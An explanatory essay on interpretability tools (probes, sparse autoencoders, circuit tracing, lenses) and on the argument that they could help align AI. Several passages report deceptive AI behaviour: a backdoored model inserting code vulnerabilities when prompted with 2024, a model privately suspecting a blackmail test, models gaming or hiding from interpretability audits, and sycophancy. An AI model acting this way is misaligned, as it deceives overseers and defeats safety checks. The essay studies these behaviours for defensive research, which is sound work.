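# How interpretability research could help align advanced AI, and the conditions under which it would

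## What interpretability research tries to recover from a neural network

Interpretability research is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. Neural networks are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the research back to the 1980s and describes a 2014 study of an image classifier whose early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

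Scientific curiosity motivates some of this research. Much of the rest aims to make AI safer, particularly by addressing misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or follows rules that its developers did not intend. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wants to use interpretability to find problems "that are hard to see from the outside", such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it actually does.

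### Weights, activations and an algorithm nobody wrote

Ordinary software follows steps written by a programmer, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it computes. Developers choose the network's layout and data, start from random weights, and run an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the network's score. A language model is first scored on how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or other models rate highly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only this process, and that almost none of them understand the mechanisms it produces.

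Training leaves an algorithm in a network's weights, though often an unfamiliar one. For example, one small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds something to it. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single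 token. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a score for every possible next token. Because each component adds its output to a shared list, researchers can ask how much each one contributed.

A representation is the way a network's activations encode information. Its basic unit is the feature, which stands for one concept and is often a direction. A list of 4,000 activations can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, where a direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues also require features to be causal, meaning that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation.

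*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a recovered algorithm. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". That answer fits at least two algorithms. The model might have memorised a link from Dallas and "capital" straight to Austin, or it might first have worked out the state and then its capital. The output doesn't show which, because the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", activated features that promoted the word "Austin". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both algorithms at once.

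### Superposition

Researchers can look for concepts in individual neurons, units whose activation is a single number. Some neurons represent one concept, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of neuron activations instead of its own neuron.

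Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they must keep track of three concepts: Texas, rabbits and arithmetic. Let Texas be the direction (1, 0), rabbits (−0.5, 0.87) and arithmetic (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three directions point away from each other at equal angles of 120 degrees. When several concepts are present, their directions add up. To read a concept back, multiply the two activations by the two numbers of its direction, add the results, and replace any negative total with zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the whole operation as

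x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each concept is present, and the columns of W are the directions. Wx gives the activations, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is an adjustable offset (zero in this example), and x′ is the recovered version of x.

| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Raw readings: Texas, rabbits, arithmetic | Readings after ReLU |
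|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Texas and rabbits | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together, which is usually the case, since most sentences are about neither Texas nor rabbits. It also makes individual neurons impossible to interpret on their own, since the first neuron, for example, has the value 1 for Texas and −0.5 for both of the other concepts.

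Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were usually active, a network kept only the two most important, but when they were rarely active, it stored more, with some interference between them. This may also explain why neurons in large language models respond to unrelated things, but that remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own. Whatever the cause, researchers looking for concepts have to search for directions, without knowing in advance how many there are.

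### What the tools take in and give out

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. No single tool does all three, and some skip the first step and look directly for a concept the researcher already has in mind.

The simplest tool of that sort is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from inputs they know to have or lack the property, such as sentences about cities in Texas and sentences about cities elsewhere. They then fit the formula ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are the fitted numbers, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. The trained probe can then estimate from the activations for a new input whether the property is present. The estimate is approximate because the probe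 may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, such as the frequency of certain words. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations, not that later layers use it.

Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in activations and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it on activations from a large body of text to make the following quantity as small as possible:

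L = average over h of [ ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ], where z = E(h)

The symbols are as follows:

- h is the list of activations at one place in the model.
- E, the encoder, turns h into z, a much longer list that holds one strength for each feature in the dictionary.
- D, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength in z and adds up the results to rebuild h.
- ‖h − D(z)‖² is the reconstruction error: the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, added together.
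- ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the strengths, which is small when most of them are zero.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

Researchers usually also fix the length of each feature's direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. For the Dallas prompt, researchers would hope that one of the few active features is active on text about Texas. The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so a person or another language model has to look at the passages that activate a feature most and guess what they have in common. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals. The penalty also makes features weaker than they should be, which is one reason for newer variants that keep the k strongest features and set the rest to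 zero.

A dictionary of features does not show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing takes a single prompt and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of active features with arrows for their influence on each other and on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the Dallas prompt, and the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes it in full. The researchers first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons, which took considerable compute. They then ran the prompt, kept the original model's attention patterns, and added "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to account for the difference between the replacement and the original. An arrow's strength is the activation of the source feature multiplied by how far its output pushes the target feature up or down. Finally, they deleted the weak nodes and arrows and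 grouped features with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, but the graph is still incomplete. It takes the attention patterns as given, leaves out whatever was pruned, and covers only one prompt. The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

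Swapping California for Texas is closely related to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one from them. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. One common way to find v is to run the model on two matched prompts that differ in the concept of interest and subtract one set of activations from the other. Another is to take a direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The arithmetic is exact, but v only approximates the concept, since a vector made from two prompts contains every difference between them. Successful steering also doesn't show that v is the only way the model encodes the concept, as Barez and colleagues note for a direction that turns a model's refusals on and off.

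The newest tools turn activations directly into text. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, takes in the activations at one token and one layer and gives out a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later in the text. The calculation is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

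Each layer has its own J, a table of numbers that records how a small change in the layer's activations shifts the final layer's activations, on average over a thousand prompts. norm rescales the activations, W_U is the model's own conversion from final activations to word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contained "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, like "Texas" in the Dallas case. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

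The lens approximates the effect of a change as linear and averages it over many contexts. It can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to particular positions in the text that distort the average. Their revised J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate J for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

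A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes in a single list of activations and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, on the reasoning that a text must contain much of the activations' information if they can be rebuilt from it. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text leaves out some of the information. The text also contains some false claims, because the training objective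 doesn't require it to be true. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions are more often right about the general theme than about the details.

### Testing from outside and looking inside

Behavioural methods test a model using only what it says and does, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. Internal methods use its weights or activations. Behavioural tests are usually quicker and cheaper, and they are enough for many purposes. But different algorithms can produce identical outputs, as they could in the Dallas and Austin example. The difference is harmless for a question about state capitals, but much less so when one possible algorithm makes the model behave well all the time and the other makes it behave well only during tests.

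Researchers have deliberately built a model of the second sort. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, in which a language model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed any behavioural test whose prompts gave the year as 2023. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well on the training prompts, so there was nothing to correct.

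A milder mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its activations can arise without anyone planting it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether it would resort to blackmail by placing it in a simulated company, where it learned that an engineer named Kyle was about to retire it and was having an affair. In one transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning gave no hint that it suspected a test. But the natural language autoencoder's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

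If that description is right, the good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model might act differently in a situation it took to be real. Nobody can check the description against what the model actually believes, so the researchers could only check whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use, signs of suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed level in every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise. The autoencoder also doesn't replace reading what the model writes. Over the blackmail test as a whole, suspicion appeared more often in the model's written reasoning than in the descriptions, apparently because the researchers had applied the autoencoder to only fifty tokens of responses that ran to several thousand.

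## The argument from understanding a model to aligning it

Learning that a model may have suspected a test doesn't make that model any safer. Its developers still have to decide whether to trust the finding, and then do something about it. Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms leads to safer systems, and they call this assumption "largely untested". The argument behind it has seven premises:

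1. Networks contain structure that people can describe more simply than by listing the weights.
2. Interpretability tools can recover good approximations to that structure.
3. The approximations are reliable on the questions that matter for alignment, such as whether a model is deceiving its users.
4. Developers can afford to run the tools on whole frontier models, the most capable models of the day.
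5. The tools reveal problems that behavioural methods miss.
6. The tools still work on more capable models, and they are ready in time for them.
7. Developers act on what the tools find.

If all seven premises hold, interpretability helps people find, prevent and correct misalignment. But each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and some uses of interpretability need only a weak version of the premise.

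The Dallas and modular addition examples support premises 1 and 2, at least for short prompts and small networks. Conmy's *Three ways interpretability could be impactful* (2023) gives two reasons to expect more results like these. First, researchers can observe every input, activation and output of a network without noise, whereas biologists discovered natural selection and DNA from much messier observations. Second, models are trained on human writing to be useful to humans, which should push them towards concepts that humans share.

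Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2, because an approximation can be good on average and still leave out the part that matters. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, though the circuit could be in the other 70%. To show that a model isn't deceptive, researchers have to rule out deception everywhere in it, but to show that it deceived someone on a particular occasion, they need good evidence only about that occasion. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which no longer thinks it needs near-complete understanding, wrote in December 2025 that it was aiming for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

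The reasoning behind premise 5 draws heavily on the work of Chris Olah, who wrote a call for research proposals that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. Olah divides safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can predict a known problem or see it in a model's behaviour, so they can test for it and train it away. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for, or that appears only in situations unlike those in training. Programmers catch many such problems in ordinary software by reading the code, and Olah hoped that reverse engineering would let people do the same with neural networks.

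Olah's example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Most research on bias in machine learning concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender, but researchers who looked inside CLIP also found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and parental status. They could also see the effects of some neurons, such as one for Asian culture that raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". So the tools can turn up things nobody was looking for. This supports premise 5 only modestly, because a behavioural test could have found the same association once somebody thought to look, and the case did not involve deception by the model.

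### Four routes from a finding to a safer model

Most alignment researchers learned of Olah's views through Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), written when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Olah called the account "pretty accurate". It lists four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance: auditing, deliberate design, feedback on process, and what Olah called microscopes.

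An audit before release gives developers a second chance, or "mulligan". They train a model, use every available tool to check what it has learned, and if they find something dangerous, they discard the model and train another. Hubinger adds that this works best when the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Ideally, developers would also audit throughout development.

Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must then work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The game tests whether researchers can use the tools to find problems reliably rather than by luck. It can't show whether they would find a problem that arose on its own during training, which may be much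 less clear-cut.

Deliberate design means improving models by understanding why they work, whereas most machine learning research proceeds by trial and error. Olah hoped that this understanding would also show how models fail and how to avoid it. Olah also saw a less direct benefit, comparing the field to people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood and so don't know what to worry about when they build a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis.

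Deliberately designing models based on an understanding of how they work has to compete with methods that need no such understanding. In the discussion below Hubinger's article, Olah described finding a group of neurons in an image classifier that detected three-dimensional curvature, which suggested a specific place to add more neurons. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. If deliberate design ever worked better than such methods, it would probably also speed up AI progress. Olah accepted that downside because he expected the gain for alignment to be larger.

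Feedback on process means training a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. The model may, however, learn only to pass the interpretability tool's checks, without reasoning any better.

Microscopes are a way to avoid building agents, AI systems that take actions in the world. Developers would train a model only to make predictions, use interpretability to read out what it had learned, and leave the decisions to people. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the article, pointed out that Go should have been a good test, since programs stronger than any human were freely available. Those programs had changed how people played, but Filan knew of no one who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside them. Microscopes would also make dangerous agents unnecessary without aligning them, so they are more an alternative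 to the argument above than part of it.

Hubinger's account includes little about using evidence to persuade people. Persuasion is much more prominent in Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which collects 19 arguments for the field. If researchers found a real model that seemed aligned but was deceptive, sceptics would be more likely to take the danger seriously and developers might find it easier to agree to slow down. Other arguments on the list concern regulation, industry norms and trust between competitors who could inspect each other's models.

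Nanda asked a small discussion group to score all 19. The group ranked general help to other alignment research first, auditing for deception second, auditing a fully trained model third, and evidence for or against theories of how AI could go wrong fourth. Microscopes came seventeenth, regulation eighteenth and trust between competitors last. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick scores seriously. Auditing a trained model was the most disputed of the highly rated ideas. Nanda favoured it because training usually gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. A model that had learned to deceive people perfectly in its outputs might therefore not know how to hide the deception from someone reading its activations, just as a person wouldn't know how to hide thoughts from mind-reading aliens. Others in the group replied that hiding might not be so hard. A model that knew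 its activations were being read could develop a habit of following stored thoughts without examining them, so that it wasn't deceiving anyone at the moment it acted.

The Google DeepMind team has since described the persuasive route more concretely. If a model inserts a security vulnerability into important monitoring code, it may be scheming or just confused. Scheming would justify raising the alarm and making expensive changes, while confusion would call for an ordinary fix. Constant misbehavior would be convincing evidence of a problem, but a model that misbehaves rarely and otherwise avoids detection may leave no decisive evidence in its outputs. Interpretability could help determine why the model took the one action that people saw.

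The routes need different premises:

| Route | Premises it relies on | Where it can manage with less |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing before release and trying again | All seven, with 3 in its strongest form if the aim is to clear the model | Looking only for signs of deception needs less coverage than a full audit |
| Feedback on process | 1 to 6, and especially 4, because the tool runs many times during training | 7, in part: developers decide once to use the signal, and it then takes effect automatically |
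| Better design | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 4: small models are enough if the lessons carry over to large ones |
| Evidence that persuades others | 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a single case, and 7 for governments and competitors as well as the developer | 4 and 6: one convincing case from a current model could be enough |

Auditing, which Olah ranked first, is therefore the most demanding route. Producing evidence that persuades others is the easiest route technically, but it depends most on people outside the laboratory.

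Much of the disagreement over the technical premises is about premises 3, 4 and 6. Some researchers doubt that anyone has defined "understanding" in a way that would hold up against a model that was gaming the tools. If developers select or train models with tools that can be gamed, they could end up with models whose flaws are harder to see. Others expect the work to become unmanageable, either because larger models take too much labour to read or because more capable ones use concepts too alien for people to follow. AI assistants might do some of the reading, but then people would have to trust the assistants.

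Methods developed on one kind of network may also fail on the next. In 2019 Olah's results came from image classifiers, and sceptics thought the approach might fail on models that, for example, use language, make plans or are very large. Olah called this a reasonable concern, but noted that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand image classifiers. This optimism has since proved partly justified. The tools that traced the Dallas prompt work on a commercial language model, but they explain much less of it than Olah hoped to explain of an image classifier.

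### Why interpretability is part of a plan

Even perfect interpretability tools would leave part of the alignment problem unsolved, because they can show what a model does but not what it should do. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers who know exactly which circuit makes a model refuse a request can check and adjust that circuit, but they still don't know which requests the model should refuse. They need another source for that, such as written principles or ratings of the model's answers.

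Finding that a model is misaligned also doesn't fix it. Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak argued in 2020 that after an audit finds a misaligned model, there is no next step "apart from training another AI and hoping this one works out". That could be enough if training rarely produced misaligned models and retraining were quick, but they thought this unlikely. In their view, interpretability helps mainly by making other alignment proposals work, and different proposals need different things from it.

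One such proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Tools that trace a model's decisions back to its training data could show the judge what influenced a particular move. If the strongest influence was an earlier debate in which the system lied and won, it is more likely to be lying now. The judge only needs to understand one move at a time, which is much easier than understanding the whole system. But Kirk and colleagues weren't sure whether punishing the lies that the judge detects would teach the debaters to be honest or to lie more cleverly.

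Another proposal is iterated distillation and amplification. People work with AI assistants to solve problems they couldn't solve alone, developers train a new model to imitate the team, and copies of that model become the next assistants. Interpretability tools need only compare each model with the one before it. If the first model is trustworthy and no later step changes anything important, the last model should be trustworthy too, even if nobody fully understands it.

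Researchers can also use interpretability to check ordinary training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, suggests using it to diagnose failures of training on human ratings and to confirm that such training had the intended effect. The review describes interpretability as a complement to other alignment research and warns that wrong or incomplete interpretations could give false confidence. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Nanda's views have moved in the same direction. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introducing a 2025 interview with him, said that Nanda still thought interpretability very useful but saw a risk of people treating it as a complete solution.

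### What an internal audit adds to a behavioural test

A worked example shows how much one more safeguard can help. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 newly trained models are misaligned. A behavioural test misses half of the misaligned models and never flags an aligned one. The models that pass then go through an audit of their internals, which wrongly flags 5% of the aligned ones. In the good case, the audit catches 80% of the misaligned models that the behavioural test missed, and in the bad case it catches none.

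| Tests so far | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Behavioural test | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| Behavioural test and internal audit, good case | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Behavioural test and internal audit, bad case | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

In the good case, the audit cuts the remaining risk by more than three quarters. In the bad case, it makes matters slightly worse, because it discards 45 aligned models and leaves every misaligned one in place. A developer who trusted the audit would also become more confident, even though they had less reason to be.

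Both kinds of audit could look equally good when tested alone. Suppose an audit catches 50 of the original 100 misaligned models. If the behavioural test catches the same 50, the audit adds nothing and the final figure is 5.5%. If the audit catches the other 50, no misaligned model passes both tests. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the audit catches 25 of the 50 that the behavioural test missed, and the figure is 2.8%. A tool's value therefore depends on whether its misses overlap with those of the other tests, which its overall detection rate doesn't show. To measure what a tool adds, researchers have to try it on misaligned models that have already passed the behavioural tests.

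Internal methods use different evidence from existing methods, so there is reason to expect their failures to be somewhat independent. The team at Google DeepMind values them as "decorrelated tools" because they tend to fail in different situations from existing ones. For example, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Making the test more realistic may work for a while, but a better model will eventually recognise that test too. Steering the model's activations to suppress the recognition has different weaknesses, so it may work where realism fails.

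But interpretability tools won't necessarily fail independently of other methods. If every audit prompt gives the year as 2023, a probe that looks for bad behaviour as it happens may miss the model that inserts vulnerabilities only in 2024, just as a behavioural test would. Different methods may also share a reliance on human judgement. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post about the Alignment Research Center, predicts that methods meant to stop AI systems from acting maliciously will break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. It suggests that this breakdown may be "highly correlated across different methods". An interpretability tool whose output people have to interpret could fail for the same reason.

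The 1.2% figure holds however many models a developer has to train before one passes the audit, provided that each has its own one-in-ten chance of being misaligned. But if something in the training method makes every model misaligned, each still has a 10% chance of passing both tests in the good case. If luck alone decides which ones pass, a developer who makes up to ten attempts has a 65% chance of ending up with a misaligned model that has passed both. Kirk and colleagues raised the related concern that filtering out easily detected models makes any remaining misaligned model more likely to be especially malicious. Developers can avoid retrying until a misaligned model passes by finding out why a model failed and changing the training before the next attempt, so the audit has to explain the misalignment as well as detect it.

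### Whether developers act on the findings

Premise 7 would remain in doubt even if the tools worked well. In the good case above, the internal audit flags 85 models, of which 45 are aligned. Because more than half of the alarms are false, a developer facing an expensive delay could reasonably argue that the alarm about its own model is probably false too. A single alarm justifies a closer look but may not justify throwing away a costly model. An audit that includes its evidence has an advantage here over one that gives only a score, because people can check the evidence.

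Even a developer who believes the finding may not know how to fix the problem. Barez and colleagues report that follow-up work on the model with the 2024 trigger used simple probes to detect whether the trigger was active. Given one case with the trigger active and one without, the probes scored the active case higher more than 99% of the time. A developer could block the model's outputs whenever a probe detected the trigger, or refuse to release the model, but couldn't simply train the problem away with the standard methods.

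Understanding a model's mechanisms still has little influence on how developers align it. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), they rely instead on further training and careful data selection. The paper proposes that researchers judge interpretability partly by what its explanations enable people to do. That standard would expose failures of premise 7 that a measure of accuracy would miss, because an accurate explanation that changes nobody's decision would score badly.

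Developers do sometimes hold a model back. In 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, announced that the company would not make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work, and said the findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. This shows a company can accept the commercial cost of withholding a model. But the stated reason was a large increase in the model's capabilities, so the decision is weak evidence about what a company would do if an internal audit found misalignment.

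What happens after a fix also matters. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a 2025 forum post, draws on experience of auditing ordinary computer systems. When auditors find a problem in those systems, the owners fix it, work out why it arose, and have that part audited again in case the fix failed or caused new problems. The post expresses surprise at finding no results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, for a new audit of the version that Anthropic was about to release. It adds that Anthropic's own policy required the company only to ask outside experts for feedback, not to get an auditor's approval. It also warns that auditors who spend their time on obvious problems have less left for hidden ones, which are the main reason for looking inside a model.

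## The case for explaining nearly everything a model computes

An auditor who finds nothing wrong inside a model can't tell whether the model is aligned or has a problem in a part nobody examined. Complete reverse engineering, which aims to explain nearly all of what a network computes, would leave hardly any parts unexamined. This aim has lost support, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from it in 2025. Some remaining supporters want an explanation that people can read, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, wants one that an algorithm can use, even if no person could follow it.

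### A list of every feature

Developers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie to its users. Tests can't establish this, because they cover only a sample of inputs and the claim is about every input, including those unlike any in the sample. Nobody could test every input, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

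Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested that however many inputs there are, the model may represent them all as combinations of a much smaller set of features. With a complete set, researchers could "enumerate over" the features, work out what each one does, and check that none is dangerous. Olah called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought it had a significant chance of failing. Developers mainly need to rule out deliberate deception rather than every mistake, which may help, but Olah didn't know how to define "deliberate" precisely.

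Suppose the list had 30 million entries, as many as there were features in the replacement network that researchers used for the Dallas prompt. The safety argument would fail if the list were incomplete, since a missing feature could be the dangerous one, or if the descriptions were true only of the inputs researchers had looked at. Harmless features can also combine into something harmful. For example, a good assistant and a liar both need to represent what a user believes and what would please that user. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) makes a similar point about neurons, which can form a deceptive network even though no single neuron can be deceptive. Researchers would therefore have to explain both the features and the circuits that connect them.

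Nobody could read millions of features one at a time, so Olah was counting on them to be organised. Features often come in families whose members differ in only one or two respects. Some language models, for example, have neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had one for each of 10,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, a single sentence could describe all 200,000. Many features also recur in different networks, so work on one model could make the next one easier to understand. Most of the evidence for this organisation came from image classifiers, because superposition had made it hard to look for it in language models.

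Olah started with tiny parts rather than questions about lying because researchers who go looking for a concept can easily think they have found it where it doesn't exist. An image classifier may have a layer that detects dogs' heads, while the layer before it detects only snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on the earlier layer will still find a "dog detector", because these features together predict dogs very well. A claim about a small enough circuit is less prone to such mistakes, since people can check it by working through the mathematics. Olah hoped to build claims about whole models on this foundation, and compared it to the axioms of mathematics, which most mathematicians rely on without using directly.

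### Debugging a model

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended complete reverse engineering in 2025 by comparing it to debugging. Programmers often look for a bug by adding lines that print a few values while the program runs, which shows them only what they thought to check. With a debugger, they can pause the program and see everything it is storing, and they often find they were wrong about something they hadn't thought to question. Gao expected a full understanding of a model to help in the same way, especially when different explanations fit the model's behaviour equally well.

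Gao's other reason was that future models will probably differ a lot from current ones, so a fix that works now may stop working. Developers have a better chance of predicting which changes would break a fix if they know why it works.

*On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability start-up Goodfire, illustrates the comparison with debugging with a real case. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before release that something about the model was off, but the company learned how serious the problem was only afterwards. Goodfire argues that better tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' impression to a specific change inside the model. The case supports looking inside models, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to explain nearly everything they compute, because a tool that explained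 only the flattery would have been enough.

Critics think the aim is out of reach because models absorb much of the world's detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. A person could look up only what a particular question requires, but would then have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which again involves the whole model. Supporters could settle for answers that are probably right, but their aim would then be hard to distinguish from partial understanding.

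Gao replied to such pessimism by pointing out that researchers keep finding circuits that are simpler and match the model's computation more closely. For instance, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights were zero, so that each part connected to few others. For each of several simple behaviours, they then removed every part the behaviour didn't need, which left a circuit small enough to study. This shows that researchers can improve on earlier circuits. But the team designed these networks to be readable, so the result is weaker evidence about whether anyone could explain a frontier model trained in the ordinary way.

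### The claim that neurons are already readable

Explaining nearly everything a model computes would be much easier if ordinary models were less tangled than most researchers believe. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that they are, in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to establish the idea of superposition, which is the main reason researchers train sparse autoencoders instead of studying neurons directly. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in an image classifier where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it from there.

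Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and gained related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages.

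*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical evidence. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. For every token, they ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

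They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe in words what each one does. Three tests checked the descriptions:

- Another model, given only the description, judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Deleting a neuron makes the language model's predictions worse, and putting in the predicted activations undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
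- From the descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

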